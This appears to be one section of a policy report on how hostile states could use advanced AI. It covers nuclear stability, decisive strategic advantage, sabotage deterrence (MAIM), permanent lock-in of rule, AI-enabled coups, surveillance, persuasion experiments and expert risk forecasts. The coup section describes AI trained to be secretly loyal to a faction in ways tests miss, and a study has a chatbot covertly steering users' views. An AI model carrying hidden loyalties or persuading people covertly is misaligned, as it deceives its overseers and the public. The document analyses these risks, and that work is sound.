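Geist and Lohn's paper came out of three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017, with 16, 19 and 15 participants. The participants agreed that AI could seriously weaken nuclear stability by 2040, but disagreed about how. At the second workshop, a group made up mostly of nuclear specialists concluded that AI could find an enemy's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent AI researcher, disagreed, arguing that the enemy could learn to fool the system. At the third workshop, officials and policy experts suggested attacking the sensors and communications instead of the AI.

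In one of RAND's scenarios, New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range weapons, collapsed. The treaty has since expired. The workshops were less accurate about AI. Geist and Lohn thought it reasonable to expect superhuman play in parts of military wargames by 2040, and wrote that most experts did not see superintelligence as imminent. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

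Pimpale's date, the mid-2030s, is about five years earlier than RAND's 2040, but the two dates mark different things, and neither is a forecast of an attack. RAND chose 2040 as the horizon for a wider research programme, according to its announcement, *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018). At its workshops, RAND examined whether AI could cast doubt on retaliation by then. Casting such doubt is much easier than making a disarming strike work. Pimpale's date refers to a fall in costs that would let a country start building what such a strike needs.

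Faster progress in AI brings the two dates forward by different amounts. Doubt about retaliation could spread as soon as governments saw what new models could do, and the Chinese studies suggest that it already has. Satellites, drones and interceptors take longer to build and deploy. For example, to put 20,000 interceptors into orbit between 2028 and 2035, the United States would have to launch about 55 a week, and the countries they were meant to disarm would see the launches.

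## One state dominating the world, and keeping its power

A state that no longer feared nuclear retaliation could start giving orders to other states. In the broadest published worst case, a state gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else, and then makes its rule permanent. The first step depends mostly on how fast AI improves and how quickly a state can turn AI into power. The second depends on what makes governments fall, and there is much more historical evidence about that.

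### The idea of a decisive advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defining it as technological and other advantages great enough for complete world domination. He thought a project that reached superintelligence only months before its rivals might be able to stop them and establish a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top.

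Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, traces the idea to the statistician I. J. Good and to the early Cold War. Good pointed out in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines could design a still better one, and so on. In the late 1940s and early 1950s, some senior American officers wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could match the American nuclear arsenal. President Eisenhower rejected such a war because of the number of people it would kill. Pimpale therefore includes political will in his definition. A state has a decisive advantage only if it could stop everyone else from developing stronger technology, and might plausibly do so.

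Bostrom's argument covers projects of any size, but a small one would need a very large gain in productivity. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of his chapter, includes an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even with that gain, the team would have only a modest share of world output.

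A large state starts much closer to matching the output of the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so its economy would equal all the others combined if it tripled while they stood still. China, with about a sixth, would need to grow fivefold. If the leader's economy grew by 30 per cent a year and the others by 3 per cent, the United States would reach that point in just under five years and China in about seven. At 10 per cent a year, the United States would take about 17 years. Economic growth alone therefore cannot make a lead of a few months decisive. Christiano thought only very fast change in AI's abilities could do that, especially if it took the world by surprise.

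### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, turned this idea into a forecast about the United States and China. His 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*, called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in 1991. The coalition destroyed Iraq's army, then the fourth-largest in the world, in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died.

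Aschenbrenner put the coalition's lead at 20 to 30 years. He expected superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, which is more than ten times the usual pace. At ten times the usual pace, a lead of two to three years would equal 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, and the American lead over China, which the AI Futures Project puts at four to six months, would equal three to five years.

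He also thought "mere months" could be enough if AI went from human level to far beyond it in that time. The first superintelligent systems might shut down a rival's forces by hacking, or threaten its leaders with drones. But AI would have to make military research 40 times faster for six months to equal even 20 years of ordinary progress.

The Gulf War is also a poor guide to world domination. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition had spent decades buying its equipment and training people to use it. Saddam Hussein stayed in power for twelve years after the war. When the United States overthrew him, it faced years of insurgency in a country with less than a tenth of the US population. Aschenbrenner expects robots to do both the fighting and the policing, so his scenario needs a large robotics industry as well as superintelligence.

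When the essays came out, Lawfare noted that he was raising money for an investment fund based on the same thesis. He therefore has a financial interest in people believing it, though that does not make the argument wrong.

### The four premises

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats the argument as a matter of government policy. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The case for a decisive advantage depends on four premises: AI speeds up AI research, the leader's advantage then widens, the leader converts that advantage into military power, and rivals can neither copy nor stop the leader in time.

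Good evidence now supports the first premise. METR's October 2026 assessment suggested that AI had already sped up progress at one leading company, Anthropic.

If two states' AI improves at the same steady exponential rate, the leader stays the same multiple ahead, so the second premise does not follow from the first. The multiple grows only if each improvement makes the next one come faster. In the simplest model of this kind, a state's capability is 1 divided by the number of months left before its breakthrough. The table compares the two patterns for a rival that is six months behind.

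| Months until the leader's breakthrough | Leader's multiple, steady growth (doubling every six months) | Leader's multiple, accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 12 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 7 |

Real progress would not follow the accelerating curve to its end, because making chips, generating electricity and running experiments take time. But the model shows how people who agree about the present gap can disagree completely about the future one. It also shows how much the rival could gain from theft, since stealing enough to cut its delay to one month would reduce the leader's multiple in the last row from 7 to 2.

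*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the belief in such a runaway lead the "dominance doctrine". Its supporters expect AI to relieve even the chip shortage by designing better chips and speeding up their production. People who expect equally fast progress but doubt that anyone could control such AI expect human extinction or permanent disempowerment instead.

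Evidence for the third premise, conversion into military power, is mixed. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, compares the cost of ideas from mathematicians and from AI. A team of mathematicians might spend $1 million to produce one long-shot idea for breaking a code, while AI could generate and test a thousand for a few hundred dollars. At 30 cents each, the AI's ideas would be better value even if each was a million times less likely to work. A year later, AI found weaknesses in cryptography.

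This saving applies only to problems whose answers are easy to check. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. Such long construction times prevent the leading state from quickly deploying what its AI invents, but they also prevent a rival from quickly replacing a submarine that the leading state has learned to find. In November 2025, Generous and colleagues wrote that they knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, but that any government with one would keep it secret.

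### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that a government that expected another state to gain total power would attack that state's AI project without waiting to find out whether the fourth premise was true. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. The threats would escalate from covert sabotage, through open cyberattacks on data centres, to missile strikes.

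Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that sabotaging AI projects would work even if nobody could prove who was responsible, because it would remove the danger before it matured. Nuclear deterrence, by contrast, threatens punishment after an attack. They consider AI projects easy to hit because data centres are too large and too hot to put underground easily, most companies' security is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of chips for months or years. The clearest trigger for sabotage would be what they call intelligence recursion, in which AI carries out AI research without people. They hope that fear of sabotage would lead states to accept inspections, and eventually an agreement that each could verify.

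A rival would first have to detect recursive self-improvement. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the deterrence proposal admits. METR needed weeks of access to a cooperating company to judge how much AI had accelerated its work. A foreign intelligence service would have to reach a similar judgement by spying, and then decide whether to risk a war over it.

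It might also have too little time. David Abecassis, one of the critics, suggests that recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months to years. Both are guesses, since this has never happened.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) raises a different objection. It argues that the threat of an attack on its AI programme gives a state no strong reason to stop, because the state loses about as much by giving the programme up as by carrying on until a rival destroys it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state that carried on would have to spend heavily on protection and would face further escalation. Their answer depends on the threat of escalation being credible, but everyone wants to avoid escalation between nuclear powers.

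*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable. Delaney concludes in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that anyone who wants deterrence by sabotage should oppose SL5, the security level meant to stop the strongest state attackers. But leaving a company open to sabotage also leaves it open to theft. Governments therefore have to choose between the risk of theft and the risk of an unstable standoff, and few advocates of either strong security or deterrence by sabotage mention the other policy.

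Critics of MAIM disagree about whether to repair or abandon it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* looks for changes that would let it meet the conditions for deterrence. Wildeford is more pessimistic in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. He and Delaney have also questioned whether a decisive lead is likely when the United States and China are only months apart.

In his review, Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect a sole American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he puts the chance that China will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage at 60 per cent, and the chance that the United States will then back down at 60 per cent. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent. The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down, which could lead to a world war. These are one analyst's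 personal estimates, but they illustrate why the proposal may describe a danger as much as a remedy.

As with a nuclear first strike, the fear that a rival was close to a decisive advantage could be enough to start such a war, even if no one had one. Karl Mueller makes this point in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Hendrycks and Khoja add that Russia, with its weak AI industry, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' models.

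### The case for slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, reject the premise that a lead in AI quickly brings power. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity. Factories took decades to benefit much from electric motors, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between what a model can do, the products companies build with it, and the changes people make to use those products. Those changes are the slowest part, particularly in work where mistakes kill people, so an army has good reason to be among the last to trust a new system.

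The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a similar argument in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Germany led in chemicals before the First World War, but the United States overtook Britain because it spread machine-based manufacturing across far more of its economy. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips but never overtook the United States, which put computers to wider use. On this view, a state with the second-best AI and many engineers could outdo one with the best AI and few people able to apply it.

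Ding describes the race to build advanced AI as a sprint, followed by a marathon in which countries put it to use. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds the losses from accidents along the way. Suppose that AI brings each of two countries 10 units of benefit a year. The leader starts two years earlier but loses 4 units a year to accidents through carelessness, while the follower loses 1. The follower's total benefit overtakes the leader's six years after the leader began. If both countries lost the same amount to accidents, the follower would never catch up, so the result depends on the leader being worse at managing risk.

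The history of electricity is less relevant to a single decisive weapon. The Manhattan Project produced an atomic bomb in about three years without the wider economy having to adopt nuclear physics. AI could also speed up its own adoption, since it can do much of the engineering and paperwork that slowed earlier technologies. In 2026, AI hacking tools spread among states and criminals within months, though software does not need factories. The slow-adoption view is therefore most convincing for whole economies and large armed forces, and least convincing for codes and computer networks.

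*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, a 2019 AI Impacts essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later wrote *AI 2027*, argues that one project could gain a decisive lead even if AI advances gradually. The essay responds to the objection that rivals would follow too closely. According to this objection, one project rarely produces more innovations than the rest of the world combined, others learn its methods through trade and theft, and weaker states form coalitions against the strongest.

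Pimpale considers this less likely than a lead from a sudden jump. Present systems need long training, unlike the AI that Bostrom's contemporaries often imagined, a program that could rewrite itself in hours. If AI takes months or years to go from human-level to strongly superhuman, several projects may be making that progress at the same time. Delaney notes that China might also be able to steal models until late in the process, although it would still be short of chips.

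### Dates for a decisive advantage

Most of the early dates depend on superintelligence arriving first, and none is a forecast of when a particular state will dominate the world.

| Source | Date or period | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | 2027 for AGI; military dominance within years of superintelligence | Depends on superintelligence |
| Supporters of the dominance doctrine, according to Amadori and colleagues | As early as 2026 to 2029 | Superintelligence itself |
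| Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025 | No year; months to years after AI research becomes fully automatic | Superintelligence itself |
| Miles Brundage, in Kreps and colleagues, 2025 | 2027 | AI able to do most economically valuable computer work |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | Decades | Wide adoption, without assuming superintelligence |

Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence about a year after AGI, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*. He also expected an American government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024). His AGI date no longer looks extreme compared with the AI Futures Project's latest forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If Hendrycks and Khoja's interval is right, superintelligence would follow between late 2027 and the early 2030s. The weapons would come after that, and nobody has a good estimate of how long after.

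### How rule could become permanent

*AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, Forethought, 2023) makes the fullest argument that a government could last almost indefinitely. It claims that AGI would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue fixed goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, but not that this is likely. The argument does not assume superintelligence, though AGI might need further development before it was stable enough.

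The argument begins with how a founder's goals could be preserved. Written instructions become ambiguous as circumstances change, as old constitutions do. An AI that had learned the founder's views in detail could apply them to new cases, and copies of it could survive in many places.

Copies also protect against errors. If one copy has a 1 per cent chance of giving a wrong answer, the majority of three independent copies is wrong about once in 3,400 decisions, and the majority of five about once in 100,000. Majority voting corrects random faults but not mistakes that all the copies inherited from their training.

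The institution must also keep acting on its goals. Human officials have their own ambitions, and their successors have different ones. An AI might also change as it learned from experience, so Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting an unused original copy to judge difficult cases and frequently resetting the AI that does routine work. A very cautious institution could even forbid lines of thought that might change its values. The three authors think an institution could, more likely than not, remove nearly all internal causes of drift. They are less certain about this part than the others because it depends on giving AI the goals its makers intend, which is an unsolved problem.

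Finally, the institution has to defend itself. The argument depends on the assumption that the institution either already has uncontested military and economic dominance or is set up by agreement among most of the world's powers. With that dominance, it would need only enough surveillance to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or leaving for other parts of space. A state that has locked in its rule at home but does not dominate the world lacks this protection.

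The ruler would not have to decide everything at the start. A government could first make itself secure for a few decades, then use that time to develop the technology to stay secure for a few centuries. This process might have no obvious point at which it became irreversible.

The very long time spans remain speculative. Holden Karnofsky made lock-in part of his case that this could be the most important century in history, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* he names it as a weakness of that case and calls his own treatment "pretty hand-wavy". Still, even a few centuries of domination by a hostile state would be bad enough for a worst case.

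### What ended past dictatorships

Dictators have usually lost power to the people around them. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008.

| Cause | Leaders | What AI might change |
|---|---|---|
| Coup by insiders | 205 | Soldiers and officials whom the ruler no longer needs |
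| Popular uprising | 32 | Earlier detection, and police who never refuse to shoot |
| Public pressure for democracy | 30 | Less need for the public's labour and cooperation |
| Assassination | 20 | Closer surveillance |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | Little, unless the state also dominates its rivals |

Suppose that a ruler who did not age had a 5 per cent chance each year of losing power to one of these causes. The ruler would have an even chance of lasting 14 years. That would rise to about 43 years if AI eliminated coups and nothing else changed, and to about 260 years if it eliminated every cause except foreign intervention. The two steps of the worst case are connected because only dominance over other states removes the risk of foreign intervention.

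Other states can weaken a dictatorship without invading it. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that Soviet party members lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Under a world government, there would be no freer countries to compare with. New technologies also undermine old orders. The printing press, for example, helped to spread Protestantism. But a dominant government could suppress any technology that threatened it.

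It is less clear how much ageing matters. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest cause of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China. But the researcher Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing, since most lose power before they die. Ageing therefore seems to affect a regime's ideology more than how long a leader stays in power. Even if medicine could not keep a ruler alive, AI could keep the ruler's policies in place.

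### Coups with AI

A ruler who replaces soldiers with AI still depends on whoever controls the AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways in which AI could help a small group seize power. Leaders could give government or military jobs to AI that obeys them personally. Someone could train AI to be secretly loyal to a person or faction, in a way that tests fail to detect. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan and carry out a coup.

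An elected head of government could use the first method without open military force. Past leaders who tried to cancel elections or arrest their opponents needed thousands of people to obey, and some refused. If AI systems did those people's jobs and followed only the leader's orders, there might be nobody who could refuse. Democratic institutions would then offer less protection than usual, because they depend heavily on officials refusing illegal orders. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a related risk, small but serious, that human-level AI could concentrate the world's economy so radically that democratic institutions would break down.

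A coup could turn a state that others trusted with an AI lead into a hostile one, without changing the balance of power between countries. Aschenbrenner hopes that a democratic alliance will win the AI race and then offer other countries a settlement. His plan depends on the alliance's governments remaining democratic while they hold more power than any government has ever had.

Secret loyalties could also weaken a dictatorship. An engineer or foreign spy who tampered with a ruler's AI army during its training might control the whole force at once, whereas a plotter in an ordinary army has to win over one commander after another. A ruler could guard against this by using several AI systems from separate teams, but would then have to worry about which to believe. AI would probably reduce the number of potential plotters, but not to zero.

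Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers audit models for hidden loyalties, that governments require military AI to obey the law, and that no single official control all of it. These measures need to be in place before AI takes over the jobs, because a government that already commands a loyal AI force would have little reason to accept them.

### Surveillance

Surveillance needs superintelligence less than any other part of lock-in does. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff for a population of 16 million, or roughly one for every 180 people. It also had many informers, but it could read only a fraction of what people wrote.

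AI could read nearly everything a population writes. At RAND's figure of half a cent per thousand tokens, reading 10,000 words a day for each of 16 million people would cost about $390 million a year, or less than $25 a person. For China's 1.4 billion people, it would cost about $34 billion a year. Governments would also have to collect the messages, and some people would encrypt them or stop writing anything sensitive.

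Identifying opponents accurately is a harder problem. Suppose that one person in 1,000 is a real opponent and an AI classifies 99 per cent of people correctly. In a country of 16 million, it would flag nearly all of the 16,000 opponents, but also about 160,000 loyal citizens. Aschenbrenner imagines near-perfect lie detectors that would solve this, but none exists. A ruler who arrested everyone flagged would create new enemies, though one with robotic police might not be concerned about that.

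### Persuasion

A state that could change people's minds would need less force at home and abroad. James Fearon, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, considers mass subversion one of the main threats from AGI, and more likely than the end of nuclear deterrence. The evidence that AI can persuade people is now strong. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI had beaten debate champions at changing people's minds and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

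A hostile state abroad usually has to hide what it is doing, which makes persuasion much harder. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved opinion by 21 points.

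Even a shift of 1 point might matter in a close vote, though changing someone's opinion about one policy does not necessarily change their vote. A foreign government could produce such a shift only if it controlled a chatbot that people in the target country already used regularly. This would be easier for a state whose companies supply the world's AI than for one that relies on fake accounts.

Known campaigns still use fake accounts and paid or deceived people. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence operations, according to The Record. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for. Some of the operators' claims spread widely enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed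 or republished nearly 100 articles under those names in about a dozen outlets, but their AI-written comments on social media drew little attention. OpenAI could see only the operations that used its own models, so a state running a model privately might be doing better.

At home, a ruler can persuade people openly while silencing everyone who disagrees. Neither experiment tested that combination, because the participants were free to hear opposing views as soon as the conversation ended. A government trying to make its rule permanent would block its citizens' access to those views.

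## How experts and forecasters put probabilities and years on these harms

Most writers who describe a war, an epidemic or a takeover by a hostile state with advanced AI give no probability for it. The published probabilities come mainly from surveys and forecasting tournaments, and they differ greatly. One large panel of experts gave AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks a 21 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Tournament forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe from any kind of AI by the same year at 0.35 per cent or less. Much of the difference arises because the groups defined catastrophe differently.

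### A panel of 272 experts

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see the panel's anonymous answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

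Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it might cause in the five years to September 2030. They did this once for "business as usual", with no new measures against AI risks, and once for a world in which governments and companies make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Two of the 24 risks are most relevant to hostile states.

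| Risk | Experts claiming expertise | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | With mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |

The intervals show how much the panel's average might change with a different sample of experts, not how widely opinions ranged. Individual experts disagreed sharply about how likely a catastrophe was.

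A 21 per cent chance over five years equals about 4.6 per cent a year if the danger stays constant. A 95.4 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe each year gives a 79 per cent chance of avoiding it for all five. The same calculation gives 3.9 per cent a year for power centralisation. These rates are averages, not forecasts for any single year, because an expert who expects AI to improve quickly would put more of the risk near 2030 than near 2025.

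A catastrophe in this study could mean more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to rights and institutions. The financial threshold is about seven times the damage that WannaCry and NotPetya did in 2017, so a cyberattack could count without killing anyone. Readers of the press coverage could easily have missed that deaths were not required. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opened with a one-in-five chance of mass harm "that could kill millions" and gave the $100 billion alternative further down.

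Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that weapons and cyberattacks is a broad category. It covers national programmes for autonomous weapons as well as individuals who misuse ordinary AI tools, and the experts did not say how much of the 21 per cent they attributed to states. Power centralisation is broader still, because it includes companies that grow rich while inequality rises and the permanent authoritarian rule that a dominant state might impose. An expert could have given it a high figure without expecting any country to rule the others. The two percentages cannot simply be added, because the risks overlap and one could lead to the other.

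Both figures were about 40 per cent lower when the experts assumed mitigation. Saeri and colleagues described the mitigation only briefly, so different experts may have imagined quite different policies. A hostile state with its own model could also ignore most measures that foreign companies and governments adopt. The study therefore gives little idea of how much these measures would reduce the danger from states.

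### Why tournament forecasts are so much lower

The best-known tournament on these questions, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, its participants were specialists in various global dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The organisers hoped teamwork and cash prizes would bring the two groups to agree, but the commentary *The Extinction Tournament* reported that the groups did not converge.

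Saeri and colleagues cite tournament estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent for an AI catastrophe by 2030. Their own Delphi study gives a figure of about 21 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks, but its threshold is about 1 million deaths, while the tournaments' is around 800 million, or about a tenth of humanity.

A later survey shows how much the threshold of harm alone can change an estimate. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters about two levels of harm, and it published the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by the end of 2050. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, the median was 1 per cent if AI progress is slow and 5 per cent if it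 is rapid.

The threshold does not fully explain the difference between the estimates. The median expert gave a one-in-four chance that the smaller event, if it happens at all, would come by 2031. Multiplying that by the 62 per cent chance that it happens at all gives roughly 16 per cent by that year. The Delphi panel's 21 per cent is higher, even though it covers only weapons and cyberattacks and, if the financial loss is too small to count, requires a million deaths rather than 50.

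Part of the remaining difference may come from who answered. Saeri and colleagues concede that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and their respondents rated only their own specialisms. They also cite research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did. For the smaller event, however, the institute's superforecasters were more pessimistic than its experts, giving it a probability of 70 per cent. Members of the public gave 35 per cent.

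The format of the question probably raised the Delphi figures too. An expert who had no idea what to expect could have put 20 points on each of the five levels of harm, thereby reporting a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. The panel gave every one of the 24 risks at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe even with mitigation, including the risk that AI works less well for some groups of people than for others. That seems too high for the chance that such a risk would kill a million people or cost $100 billion by 2030.

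Saeri and colleagues also report means, while the institute reports medians. If eight experts in ten say 5 per cent and the other two say 85 per cent, the mean is 21 per cent and the median is 5 per cent. Both are valid, but a worried minority affects the mean much more.

They consider their results consistent with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". This standard is generous, since 21 per cent would also be consistent with 2.1 per cent.

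### Surveys that come closer to the question of states

For *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues surveyed 111 American national security practitioners between April and July 2026, 87 per cent of whom had worked for the US government or still did. Asked to name the three greatest AI threats to the country's security, 72 per cent included misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons. Fifty-four per cent expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 7 per cent expected AI to reduce it.

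Twenty-six per cent of the respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Such a catastrophe could result from an attack, an accident or AI escaping human control. "Adversaries" can also mean terrorists, so these answers isolate hostile states no better than the Delphi study does.

The median respondent put the probability that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years at 33 per cent, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 15 to 75 per cent. (The Institute for Security and Technology's online summary, *AI and the Future of National Security*, wrongly describes the 33 per cent as the share of respondents who expected this to happen.) If these estimates are even roughly right, a state that planned to use advanced AI against its enemies would run a considerable risk of losing control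 of it.

One public forecast covers only attacks attributed to states. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) collected predictions from 67 people about attacks on critical infrastructure in the G20 countries. A two-hour outage or a loss of more than $1 million could be enough to count as significant disruption. The Delphi study's financial threshold is 100,000 times higher. The question opened in December 2025, and no qualifying attack had happened when it closed on 1 July 2026.

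The final forecast, which RAND took just before the question closed, was 4 per cent. Almost no time was left for an attack by then, so the figure is not the group's estimate for the whole six months. The rules also required a credible report that AI had played a substantial part, and a government, major security company or similar body had to link the attack to a state. The answer could therefore be "no" even if a state had caused the disruption, provided it hid its role well enough. The intrusions at American water utilities that summer would have been difficult to count even if they had all come before July, since nobody had established whether the attackers used AI.

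The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also considered whether more governments might turn authoritarian. China and Russia are the only authoritarian states among the ten largest economies, according to the index the institute used. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25 per cent chance that at least two of the other eight will become authoritarian by 2040. An authoritarian government will not necessarily attack anyone, but such changes could make a list of hostile states drawn up in 2026 out of date before some of the feared weapons exist.

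The table converts the estimates of large-scale harm to yearly rates, on the assumption that the risk is the same every year.

| Survey | Harm that counts | Period | Estimate | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, from AI | 2026 to 2050 | 62% | 3.9% |
| Saeri and colleagues | 1 million deaths, $100 billion or equivalent, from weapons and cyberattacks | 2025 to 2030 | 21% | 4.6% |
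| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | 10 million deaths, from AI | 2026 to 2050 | 10% or more, according to 26% of respondents | 0.4% or more |
| Forecasting Research Institute | A tenth of humanity, from AI | 2026 to 2030 | 0.08% with slow progress, 1% with rapid | 0.02% to 0.2% |
| Forecasting tournaments | About 800 million deaths, from AI | 2022 to 2030 | 0.01% to 0.35% | 0.001% to 0.04% |

### When forecasters expect AGI

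There are many more forecasts of when AGI will arrive than of what a state would do with it. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, about 1,900 people have forecast the date of the first general AI system. Their median forecast was 2033 in February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, and had been as much as half a century away in earlier years. Later in 2026, it was November 2030.

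The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects a much longer wait. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026 the panel's median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happens, the median year is 2050. Together, these figures imply a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80 per cent) and an even chance by around 2057, though people often quote such dates without the condition.

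| Forecasters | Median date for AGI | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |
| American security practitioners, 2026 | 2032 | 80% of respondents expected it by 2035 |
| Superforecasters on the institute's panel, 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 | – |
| AI experts on the institute's panel, 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 | 25% chance by 2039, 75% by 2065 |

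Surveys of AI researchers have produced similarly late dates. Longterm Wiki's *AGI Timeline*, a machine-written summary, gives a median AGI date of 2061 from a 2018 survey and 2047 from a 2023 survey. Both surveys are old for such a fast-moving field. At the other extreme, the AI Futures Project's forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

Different definitions of AGI account for some of this twenty-year spread. The institute's panel defines AGI as AI that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. An AI that could break into any network in the world would not meet this definition if it were only average at architecture. A state could therefore have everything it needed for a devastating cyberattack decades before any AI met the panel's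 definition.

The panel's experts may also be underestimating how fast AI is improving. They predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80 per cent reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

Predicting what a panel will agree on is also different from predicting what will happen. In 2025 the average expert thought that 23 per cent of the panel would judge AI progress to have been "rapid" by 2030. The institute first reported this as a 23 per cent probability of rapid progress, then changed the wording after readers objected, according to the comments on *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

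Forecasts on the same platform do not always fit together either. The Metaculus median for a weaker form of AGI is September 2027, and users expect superintelligence about 28 months after that, which would be January 2030. That is ten months before their median for the first general AI system, so combining the forecasts into one timeline would wrongly put superintelligence first. However, adding medians is only a rough method, and far fewer people answered the question about superintelligence.

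### From a date to a probability of harm

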